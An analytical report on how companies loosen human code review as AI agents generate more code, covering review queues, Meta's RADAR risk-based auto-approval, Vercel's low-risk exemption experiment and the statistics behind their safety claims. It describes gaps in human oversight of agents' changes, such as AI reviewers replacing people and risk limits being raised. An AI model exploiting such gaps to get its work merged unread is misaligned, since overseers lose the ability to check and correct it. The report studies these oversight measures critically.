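# How organizations relax review of AI-generated work

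## What review, change management and sign-off are for

Code review, change management and sign-off are ways of having a second person check work before it takes effect. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. Change management is the wider set of rules by which an organization authorizes, tests, records and reverses changes to its live systems. Sign-off means a named person approves work and takes responsibility for it, in software or any other field. Much of this rests on an older principle called separation of duties, under which the person who makes a change may not be the only one to approve it.

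Review, change management and sign-off developed around work produced at human speed. AI systems now write a growing share of that work, often as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as writing a code change and submitting it. Some organizations have responded by dropping human review for part of the work or by giving it to another AI system. Others still require human review, but their reviewers have stopped reading the work. How much organizations lose from these changes depends on what the review was accomplishing. Studies at Microsoft and Google found that it caught fewer bugs than its users expected but also served several other purposes.

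### The path of a change

A change starts on its author's own machine, where it affects nobody else. When the author thinks it is ready, they submit it as a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared codebase. According to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022), Facebook calls such a proposal a "diff", Google a "changelist", and most open-source projects a "patch".

The next steps differ in detail between companies, but Google's process, described in *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), is typical. The author looks over the edits and the results of automatic code analysis, then sends the change to one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author revises the code or replies, and when a reviewer has no more objections, they mark the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Automated tests also run, and a failure blocks the change unless the developer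 explicitly overrides it. Over 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments and fixes. After approval, the author can merge the change into the shared codebase.

A merged change still has to be released to users, and many organizations do this in stages so that a fault reaches few people before someone notices it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the security company sends each new version of the program it installs on customers' machines to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. If a fault gets through, engineers can revert, or undo, the merged change. Some organizations also check large changes before anyone writes code. Google Cloud, for example, requires an approved design document, which senior reliability and security experts help to review.

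Software enforces most of these rules. On GitHub, the largest host of shared code, an administrator can "protect" a branch, the version of the code from which a team builds its releases. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the administrator can require a set number of approving reviews and certain passing automated checks before any merge. One setting cancels an approval if the author changes the code afterward. Another enforces separation of duties by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to edit the pull request.

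Teams can also name required reviewers for particular files in a file called CODEOWNERS, which pairs folders or file types with people. GitHub's *About code owners* describes three limits on this requirement that are easy to miss. If a line names two owners, only one has to approve. If a line names a subfolder but no owner, anyone with write access can approve changes there. Unless CODEOWNERS itself has an owner, people can edit the list of required reviewers without approval from anyone on it.

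The settings leave other gaps. By default, administrators can bypass the protections, and a required check counts as satisfied if its status is "skipped". Since November 2021, as GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) announced, teams can also require a pull request for every change to a branch without requiring anyone to approve it. GitHub's stated reason was that some teams wanted pull requests for tracking or for running tests. That is a sensible use, but it means that an outsider can't tell from the existence of a pull request whether a second person looked at the change.

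### What review achieved before AI

The obvious purpose of review is to find defects. Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), and 44% of each group gave this as their main reason for reviewing. They then sorted 570 review comments by content. Only 78, or 14%, concerned defects, and 65 of those were about small logical errors such as an overlooked corner case. Five were about security. The largest group, at 29%, suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as clearer naming, better practice and the removal of unused lines.

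Bacchelli and Bird traced the shortfall to reviewers' difficulty understanding the changes. Reviewers told them that the hardest part of the job was working out why the author had made the change, and finding defects required the most understanding. The value of a review depended heavily on how well the reviewer knew the code. Of the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. One developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems.

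Sadowski and colleagues analyzed 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016 and found a very light process. The median change altered 24 lines, had one reviewer and completed review in under four hours. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing. Of 44 engineers surveyed about a change they had just submitted, only 2 said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 called review at Google valuable.

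Google's developers were making about 20,000 changes each workday, so if the rate of two in 44 held for all of them, review would have caught some 900 bugs a day. Two answers are far too few to support that estimate, and too few to show that review hardly catches anything. A count of comments also leaves out the bugs an author removes beforehand because a colleague is going to look. One Microsoft manager thought that the discipline of explaining code to peers mattered more than the result of the review.

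The other benefits are harder to count. The early Google employee who introduced review there told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aim was to make developers write code that others could understand. Another hope was that more than one person would know each part of the system. Developers in their first year at Google typically received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, which partly fits that account and suggests that new developers learned partly through review.

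Review also assigned responsibility. Greiler explains in *Code Reviews at Google are lightweight and fast*, a summary of the Google study, that each folder of Google's code has named owners, one of whom must approve any change to it. Google's engineers considered this gatekeeping one purpose of review, since it stops any single developer from putting arbitrary code into the product. Microsoft let its divisions and teams set such rules, and some skipped review for trivial changes. But managers there also told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to alter the code secretly. A tool can find more bugs than a human reviewer without making anyone responsible for the change or teaching a colleague how the system works.

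### Approvals without a comment

Even in these years, reviewers usually approved code without commenting, as they did for most changes in the Google study. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024), a paper from the software maintenance conference ICSME, found that 64.7% of pull requests in five large software projects had reviews without comments. The "smell" is a superficial review, and in a manually checked sample it was 3.5 times as common among reviews without comments as among those with them. Pull requests approved without comment were also more likely to be edited by their authors after approval, so reviewers never saw some of the merged code. GitHub has a setting to prevent this by cancelling outdated approvals.

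The same paper found no significant difference in how often the underlying issues had to be reopened. Reopening is a crude measure of quality, since many faults never lead anyone to reopen the original issue, but the finding is evidence against treating every silent approval as a failure. A reviewer may have nothing to say about a correct two-line change.

In *The Merge Is the Signature*, an essay on a personal blog, Voss points out that a careful reading, a hurried click and an automatic rule all leave the same "approved and merged" entry in the history. An auditor or an engineer tracing a fault cannot tell from that entry how much attention went into the approval.

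### Exemptions before generative AI

Machines were submitting changes long before language models could write code, and organizations had already exempted some of those changes from individual human review. The most familiar example is the dependency update. Most programs rely on libraries that other people maintain, and bots such as Renovate and Dependabot open a pull request when a new version of a library appears. Renovate has a built-in option to merge these requests without a human, and a short script does the same for Dependabot. Voss defends the practice for minor updates that pass their tests, arguing that they would otherwise usually wait six weeks for a person who would not have read them anyway. That seems right, but it leaves the organization relying on its tests and on the library's publisher, since none of its own people reads the new code.

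Google's bulk edits are a more instructive case because Google thought carefully about where people should be involved. An infrastructure team sometimes needs to make the same change in hundreds of thousands of places, such as replacing an outdated function. Wright describes the procedure in *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter on how Google builds software. The team writes a short proposal with its reasons and the expected size of the change, and a committee of about a dozen people considers it. A tool then generates the edits, and another tool, Rosie, splits them into small pieces, tests each one and sends it for review.

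At first the pieces of each bulk edit went to the owners of the affected code, as the ordinary rule required. The owners often gave them only a cursory look because they trusted the infrastructure teams so much. Google then began sending most pieces to a single "global approver" who understands the particular transformation. Software compares each piece with the expected pattern and approves the ones that match, and the approver examines only the exceptions, such as pieces with merge conflicts. This lets Google merge thousands of changes a day. Greiler writes that Google reviews every change without exception. The bulk edits formally comply, but in practice a person vets the transformation once and software automatically approves most of the instances.

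This works because the transformation is fully specified. If the pattern is right, an edit that matches it is very probably right too, and most bulk edits hardly affect what the program does. But an agent building new features writes each pull request from scratch, so a person who has reviewed even a hundred of them has only sampled its work and has not checked the next one. An organization that wants to exempt an agent's changes therefore needs another basis, such as statistics on how past changes turned out or a prediction of each new change's risk.

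### A lighter path for content: CrowdStrike, July 2024

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). No AI wrote the update, but the case is relevant because the company had two ways to send changes to customers' machines, and the faulty update went through the one with lighter review.

CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of its program, then released them in the stages described above. A second kind of update, Rapid Response Content, listed patterns of suspicious behavior for the installed program to look for. CrowdStrike classed this as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver", and needed to ship it quickly as new threats appeared. It checked each of these updates with an automated validator, then released them without a staged rollout.

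CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure back to February, when the company released a template for a new type of detection. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months, because the tests and the first updates built on the template accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never read it. One of the July 19 updates required a specific value there. The validator passed the update because it was written to expect 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the program then tried to read a 21st value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

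CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template in March with one trial update. It did not repeat that test for each later update, and relied on the March result, the validator and four earlier updates that had caused no trouble. Those four updates were weak evidence because none had used the faulty field. CrowdStrike reverted the faulty update after 78 minutes, which spared machines that came online later, but a great many had already received it. Without a staged release, there had been no small first group in which to notice the crashes. The company then began testing every new update of this kind and releasing it first to a small "canary" group and then to successively larger ones.

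None of the six findings in the root cause analysis concerns a missing human reviewer, and it is far from clear that a person reading the July update would have spotted a mismatch that lay in a different file. The outage is therefore poor evidence for human review as such, but better evidence about exempting changes by category, because the label "configuration" accurately described the update's form but was a very poor guide to how much damage it could do.

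### Four kinds of relaxation

Organizations can loosen a check on AI-generated work in four main ways:

- They waive the rule for a class of work. A team lets a bot merge minor library updates whenever the tests pass.
- They put an AI reviewer in the human's place. An AI system examines a pull request, and its approval satisfies a requirement that once took a colleague.
- They keep the rule, but nobody reads. A developer approves four hundred lines in a few seconds because a teammate is waiting, which is known as rubber-stamping.
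- They move the limit of an exemption they already have. A team that exempted changes of up to 20 lines raises the figure to 100.

A single practice can combine several of these. Google's code owners were already skimming the bulk edits when the company handed approval to pattern-matching software. Wright also mentions in a footnote that the committee's threshold for approving such edits fell as experience grew and costs dropped. Each step may have had a good reason. But safety researchers call it drift when a standard loosens gradually without anyone treating the loosening as a change of policy, and to the people involved it can look just like learning from experience.

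Any of the four can happen openly or quietly. A relaxation is quiet if the organization never announces it, so that people who depend on the check assume it is still there. It is also quiet if nobody owns it, meaning that nobody has the authority to withdraw it and must answer for the results. A missing record has a similar effect, because nobody can later tell which changes were merged without human review. Voss's remedy is to keep automatic merges permanently recognizable as automatic in the history. Without measurement, such as comparing how often engineers revert exempted and reviewed changes, the organization cannot know whether the exemption is doing harm.

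An exemption can meet some of these criteria but not others. Google's bulk edits have a written proposal, a committee and a named approver, and the company has described the whole arrangement in public, though with less detail on measurement. The tools that submit these edits ignore any test that has recently given erratic results, so a real fault could occasionally go undetected. Wright reports that this happens very rarely, but gives no figure.

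## More output than reviewers can read

Reviewers can read only so much code in a day. When people wrote all the code, the same developers wrote and reviewed it, so they rarely produced code much faster than they could review it. Agents increase the amount of code but not the number of reviewers. The queue of unreviewed changes can then grow long even while reviewers still have some spare time.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

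Suppose a team can review 50 changes a day. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time W, in days, that a change spends waiting and under review:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 40 arrivals a day, the delay W is 1/(50 − 40), or 0.1 day, which is 48 minutes of an eight-hour working day. With 48 arrivals, W is 0.5 day, so a 20% rise in output makes the delay five times as long. At 50 arrivals, the queue never settles around an average length. Above 50, the backlog keeps growing, so a team that receives 60 changes a day falls behind by another ten every day.

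Review delays grow before the team reaches its limit because changes arrive irregularly. A queue builds up in busy periods and reviewers clear it in quiet ones, but they can't save idle time from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. Each backlog lasts longer when they have less spare capacity.

The formula describes a single reviewer, or a team that works like one, taking changes in order of arrival. Changes must arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times must vary randomly around a steady average, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Real teams break all of these conditions. Their reviewers work in parallel, and agents may submit work in bursts. These differences change the numbers but don't remove the steep rise near capacity.

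Two other assumptions matter more here. One is that arrivals don't depend on the queue, although developers with many changes awaiting review may hold back new ones. The other is that capacity is fixed, but reviewers with a long queue can raise it at any time by reading less carefully, which has the same effect in the formula as becoming more efficient.

### How fast output has grown

At some companies, output has grown much faster than anyone could add reviewers. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, merged an average of around 2,500 changes a day into its main codebase in May 2026 and reported over 30,000 a day "as of September". The later figure looks like a peak, since the company's chart, which the software developer Willison (2026) describes in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9.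 Anthropic also replaced ordinary pull requests with a new kind of change request that summer, so part of the growth may come from counting smaller units.

Even 17,000 is nearly seven times the May figure. Reading that many changes at five minutes each would occupy about 177 people full-time. Anthropic adds that every bottleneck it removes immediately leads to more code, so extra review capacity may not shorten a queue for long.

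Growth at Salesforce, a large business software company, was milder, but the changes also got bigger. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that code volume rose by about 30% as AI tools spread, and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines, far above the 24-line median in the Google study. Reviewers can get through fewer changes a day when each is bigger, just as more are arriving.

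Salesforce's review delays grew every quarter, but the time reviewers spent on the largest pull requests leveled off or fell. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with those changes, though they were introducing Salesforce's own review tool and gave no figures for the decline. Large generated changes may also take less time to review because they can be repetitive. Still, reviewers who run out of time have to skip something, and they can save the most time by skipping parts of a thousand-line change.

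### A company that ordered output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how review responds to the increased output. It covers a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff in June 2025 with a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. The anonymous company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis.

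The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and usage logs showed when each developer worked with AI coding tools. Early adopters were already unusually productive, so comparing users with non-users would have been misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use had stayed the same. This is a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people adopted the tools at different times. The main estimates rest on the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools.

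Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase came across all developers at once in early 2026, and they cannot tell from the data how much of it AI caused. Developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

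Review did not keep pace. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The kind of review a pull request received also changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
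| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Multiplying these shares by the roughly threefold growth in volume suggests that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. By the same rough arithmetic, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

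He and colleagues tracked the time within which nine in ten merged changes were finished, counting from the first saved edit. It peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a human comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because a smaller share of changes went through this slower process. Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

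Despite all this, reverts did not rise as a share of pull requests, and across the company the share fell slightly. Reverts per developer increased by 1.4 times, but pull requests per developer increased by 1.8 times. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they were probably just busier.

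This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against slower damage. He and colleagues had no incident records, and they could not count bugs that developers left in place or fixed without a revert. A revert rate also would not show whether fewer people now understood the code. The company was a favorable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories. In its older repositories, the gain in output was small and not statistically significant.

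### Slower review at other companies

Overload does not always make review less thorough. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), Harvard economists Chen and Stratton compared records from 718 firms before and after the firms adopted AI coding tools. Once firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Much of the extra code never became finished software. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes other research with a similar result, which it also attributes to the human steps after coding.

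Chen and Stratton updated their paper in November with data from 655 firms. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports that pull requests rose by 35.7% after firms adopted agents, and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Firms shifted labor from coding, where it fell by an estimated 22.7%, to review, where it rose by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

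Woodruff, who writes about software development, had argued days earlier that most overloaded teams rubber-stamp changes, but he withdrew the claim after reading these results. He still suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics, as all of these do, are more disciplined than most. The size of the increase probably matters too. A firm may be able to handle a third more pull requests by moving some developers from writing code to reviewing it, but that is much harder when volume triples, as it did at the company studied by He et al.

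A survey by LeadDev, which publishes for engineering leaders, gives broader but weaker evidence. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that ...*, reports that LeadDev questioned 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 completed the survey. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. It sells AI code review, so it benefits from the idea that human reviewers are overloaded. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. More said that review had slowed since they adopted AI (38%) than that it had sped up (25%).

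In the same survey, 47% said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. This usually seems to supplement human review, since 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

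Only 14% said their organizations had clearly defined standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Another 42% reported inconsistent guidelines, and a further 42% said each team decides for itself. Twenty-two percent said their organizations track defects that reach production.

### Targets set by management

Some companies have asked for the extra output. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, set a goal of doubling productivity. The engineering team at Honeycomb, which makes software-monitoring tools, set out to do the same in a year. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays roughly doubled from about 30. Other companies expect employees to use AI. A study by He and colleagues cites Shopify, which made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not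 adopt the tools. The company they studied is anonymous and may be one of those named here.

The Anthropic team that builds the coding agent Claude Code has a target for review itself. It wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved and no increase in reverts or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). That human can be the author, so a change can merge without a second person reading it. Management thus stated publicly that it intended to reduce human review, and named the results that would count against doing so. The team tracks human approvals per pull request, human comments, and how long changes wait for a person. From June to September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%.

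The link between output targets and review is mostly inferred. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review overtook human review within months of the email. But everyone received the email at the same time, so its effect can't be separated from that of any other company-wide change that summer. Output barely changed when the email went out and grew only as developers used the tools more. An increase of the same size would have overloaded reviewers even without a target.

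Such targets are still likely to put pressure on review. A quick approval counts as much as a careful one toward a target for merged pull requests, and the company's measure of success reflected none of the changes in the table above. The incentive may also get stronger. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, but by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. He worries that managers will ask for faster approvals and get them through looser automatic approval, because a dashboard of approval times would look the same whether review had become more efficient or less strict.

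### Ways to keep the queue stable

A team whose review queue keeps growing has to raise its review capacity or reduce the number of changes that need review. Adding reviewers takes time to help because they need to know the code. In the data Woodruff describes, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Meanwhile, agents may be producing code that nobody on the team knows well.

Teams can also submit less code, though this is hard to combine with a target for merged pull requests. Woodruff recommends generating half as much code, capping the size of each change and having authors review their own generated code before anyone else sees it. Splitting a large change into small ones helps only if the pieces are easier to understand, since the total amount of code stays the same. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) surveyed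 2,590 developers at a multinational software company. They rated three strategies among the most useful: making authors do more of the work, giving review more organizational support and directing reviewers' attention to what matters most.

Better tools can speed up reading. Salesforce's tool groups related edits from different files so that a reviewer can follow one idea at a time. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Uber's tool estimates the risk of each change and points reviewers to the riskier ones. Gergely also passes on complaints from engineers that some colleagues now simply approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments. To tell faster reading from skimming, a team would have to check what its reviewers miss, for example by tracing production defects back to the reviews where they were missed.

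Automated checks save human time if they catch faults before a person looks, but they also produce findings that someone has to assess. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Murphy-Hill found no correlation between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests, though the most overloaded developers may be the keenest to use these tools, which could hide a benefit. As long as a person must approve every change, an AI reviewer adds capacity only to the extent that the person reads less or faster.

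Exemptions remove changes from the human review queue. If a team with capacity for 50 changes a day receives 60, it can exempt a third of them and return to 40 arrivals and a delay of 0.1 day, without hiring anyone. In practice the delay probably falls less than this, because teams tend to exempt changes that reviewers could handle quickly. Exemptions still work faster than any other remedy, but output keeps growing. When the team reaches 75 changes a day, exempting a third leaves 50 for people to read, and the queue once again never settles. The team then has to widen the exemption or go back to the slower remedies.

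## Exempting changes by predicted risk

Several companies use software to predict how risky each change by an AI agent is, and merge the ones it rates safest without human review. They assess changes individually because agents' work follows no fixed pattern that a person could check once.

Meta has published the most detailed account of such a system. Meta (2022) wrote on its engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", but it had dropped that rule by 2026. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Over one year, changes per developer rose by 51%, and the paper attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. The changes that people merged also became about twice as long. Together, these increases suggest that each developer was producing roughly three times as much code as a year before. The share of changes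 reviewed within 24 hours shrank, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

### How RADAR handles a change

Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which puts each change through a series of checks. A change that fails any check goes to a human reviewer, as before.

RADAR first sorts changes by who or what wrote them. Some come from fixed transformations like Google's bulk edits. A person approves the transformation once, and its edits then skip the risk score and the AI review. Other bulk edits come from a language model and vary from file to file, so each needs its own check. Another source is RACER, Meta's agent for maintenance chores such as removing unused code or repairing tests. RACER follows "runbooks", prewritten instructions for one type of task, and was merging about 3,000 changes a week at the time of the study. The remaining changes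 come from people, who may also have used AI.

RADAR then applies eligibility rules. A RACER runbook needs a 60-day record with no incidents, few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers, and enough merged changes to make that record meaningful. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 changes. Meta permanently blocks certain runbooks that have caused incidents or touch sensitive areas. Human authors qualify through their job or by having committed more than ten changes in the past year. They must also have an on-call rotation, a group of engineers who respond when the system fails. Whatever the source of a change, RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law and anything that needs extra reviews.

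A machine-learning model then predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident. Meta expresses the result as a percentile. With a limit at the 20th percentile, only the safest 20% of changes pass. The default limits depend on the source:

| Source of the change | What qualifies the source | Risk limit | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformation | A person approved the transformation | None | No |
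| AI-generated bulk edit | A person reviewed its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook | A clean 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks on an approved list | Yes |
| Human author | Role, experience and on-call duty | Safest 5% | Yes |

People face the strictest limit. This makes some sense because a runbook repeats one narrow task and has a record to judge it by. But each organization inside Meta can set its own limits. One has loosened its limit for bots so much that the risk score excludes almost none of their changes, and that organization relies on the AI review instead.

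For that review, a language model reads the edits and sorts them into safe and risky types. Formatting, added tests, logging and the removal of unused code count as safe. Suspected bugs, security weaknesses and large structural changes count as risky, and any one of these sends the change to a person. To exempt a change, the model must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues do not report how often the model is right when its rating is that high.

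A bot's change that passes every check merges after a set waiting period, during which a person can still reject it. At RADAR's peak of 25,000 reviewed changes a day, this last safeguard depends on someone knowing which changes to look at. Changes by human authors can qualify for two levels of exemption. At the first level, a change can merge immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterward. If the change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review too. The author can always ask for a human reviewer instead.

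### Meta's comparison with other changes

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Engineers reverted RADAR's changes at one third the rate of other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues report that these differences are statistically significant. However, RADAR picks the changes least likely to cause trouble, so they should lead to fewer reverts and incidents whether or not anyone reads them.

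The paper contains an example that shows how large this selection effect can be. Suppose the risk score flags 10% of changes, and that 10% includes 60% of the changes that cause incidents. The other 90% of changes then cause only 40% of the incidents. Per change, the flagged group is 13.5 times as dangerous:

(0.60 / 0.10) / (0.40 / 0.90) = 13.5

This gap would exist even if people reviewed every change equally well. RADAR's criteria are much stricter than the example's, because they add a track record and an AI review to the score, so selection alone could plausibly produce a ratio of 50. Selection would also explain why the gap is much wider for incidents than for reverts, since the score mainly predicts incidents.

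The comparison could even hide an increase in incidents. Suppose RADAR's changes would have caused incidents at one hundredth the usual rate with human review, and caused them at one fiftieth without it. Dropping the review would have doubled their incidents, but Meta's published figure would be the same.

Meta could have made a fairer comparison by sending a random sample of RADAR-approved changes to human reviewers anyway, or by comparing RADAR-approved changes with pre-RADAR changes that had similar risk scores. Adams and colleagues did neither, and they acknowledge that the lack of random assignment leaves room for other explanations. The closest they come is a footnote reporting that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

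The right question is whether a reviewer would have caught the fault, and the experts' answer that one would not have counts in RADAR's favor. People who know how a fault turned out tend to find it more obvious than it was, so hindsight should have pushed the experts toward the opposite answer. But the footnote doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how the experts judged them, and nobody seems to have asked the same question about reverts.

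The published rates may also be too low, because they divide by all the changes RADAR reviewed, including some 200,000 that it did not merge. Only a merged change can cause an incident or need reverting. If all the counted failures came from changes RADAR merged, and the comparison group contains only merged changes, the true rates are 1.6 times as high. The revert rate would then be a little over half the normal rate instead of one third, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the normal rate instead of one fiftieth.

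### Doubling the risk limit

Meta also relaxed RADAR while it was running by raising a risk limit from the 25th to the 50th percentile, which doubled the share of changes that could meet it. Afterward, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, and 26.31% passed the checks that let a change merge before being reviewed. Adams and colleagues don't report either rate from before the increase, so its effect on them is unknown.

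They conclude that the new limit increased automation "without degrading safety". Their evidence is the same figures of one third and one fiftieth, which cover every change RADAR had reviewed, both before and after the new limit took effect. These combined figures might not show a rise in incidents under the looser limit.

The most useful figure would be the incident rate among the changes that the new limit let in, those between the 25th and 50th percentiles. The model predicts that these are riskier than the changes RADAR was already merging. If Meta judges each new limit by the average incident rate for all exempted changes, the many very safe ones will make every extension look acceptable for a long time. Adams and colleagues nevertheless recommend loosening cautious limits step by step as confidence grows. Meta has at least disclosed the new limit, which is better than changing it without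 telling anyone.

The paper reports that median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% fall would bring it to zero. The paper probably means that human-reviewed changes took several times as long. Median review time was 35% lower. Selection also explains part of both differences, because RADAR handles the easier changes, which would have moved faster anyway.

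### Vercel's experiment

A smaller exemption at Vercel, a web-hosting company that also sells AI tools to developers, allows a better comparison. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a codebase that includes the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and customer dashboards. The codebase receives over 400 pull requests a week, which used to take an average of 29 hours to merge once they were ready for review.

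Vercel uses a language model to read each pull request and label its risk HIGH or LOW. Changes to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity should get HIGH. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are still switched off should get LOW. The model has to quote evidence from the code before it gives a label, so that it doesn't pick one first and justify it afterward. If it finds no evidence of risk, the label defaults to LOW. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that touches 100 or more files is always HIGH, and files with required owners always need a human review.

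Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the model labeled pull requests without affecting how anyone handled them, and the company spent about three weeks adjusting the model's instructions until the labels were accurate enough. In the second, the model posted its label and reasons on every pull request, and engineers could mark mistakes. In the third, LOW changes began to get automatic approval. Authors could still request a review, and HIGH changes still required one.

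Vercel also decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate exceeded 5.1% (three times the normal 1.7%), if rollbacks of deployed versions exceeded 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against the idea. None of this happened, and Vercel made the exemption permanent. In this codebase 58% of pull requests now merge without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen to 10.9 hours.

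During the experiment, 671 LOW changes merged without review, and engineers reverted none of them. Another 513 LOW changes received optional reviews, and engineers reverted two of them (0.39%). Because all 1,184 changes had the same label, these two groups are much more comparable than those in Meta's figures. However, authors chose which changes to have reviewed and may have asked for help with the ones that worried them, which would make the reviewed group riskier to begin with.

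There were also too few reverts to conclude much. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Even if skipping review doubled the chance of a revert, this would still happen about 8% of the time. Vercel's statement that skipping review "made no measurable difference" is accurate, but an experiment this small could hardly have detected a difference between rates this low.

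### What zero in 671 can rule out

A simple calculation shows how much comfort to take from a clean record. If each change has a probability p of being faulty, and faults are independent, the chance of seeing none in n changes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives

p ≈ 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 671 changes, the upper bound is 3/671, or 0.45%. Vercel used a slightly different method and got 0.6%. Both are below the 1% that it had set as its safety threshold, but both are above the 0.39% in the reviewed group.

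A bound of 0.45% is low enough for ordinary mistakes, since few organizations would keep a slow approval process to prevent one harmless revert in 200 changes. It is much less reassuring for rare, severe faults, such as exposing customer data. If such a fault occurs once in 1,000 changes, Vercel still had a 51% chance (0.999⁶⁷¹) of seeing none in 671 changes.

At more than 230 exempted changes a week, such a fault would occur about once a month. Vercel would need about 3,000 exempted changes without such a fault, or 13 weeks at that pace, to bring the upper bound down to one in 1,000. It tracks reverts and rollbacks every week, so it is collecting evidence, at least about faults that somebody notices.

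The stop rule on reverts was far too loose to protect the exempted group. Its 1.7% baseline covered all changes, including risky ones, while engineers reverted only 0.39% of reviewed LOW changes. The 5.1% limit is about thirteen times that rate and would have ended the experiment only after engineers reverted 35 of the 671 changes. The 1% threshold was more sensible, but Vercel does not list it among the conditions for stopping.

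### Different designs at other companies

Ona, which sells tools for running coding agents, uses a fixed list of criteria instead of a risk score. According to *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026), a change qualifies for auto-approval only if it is under 1,000 lines and does not modify any of five kinds of sensitive material, including database migrations, login logic and audit logs.

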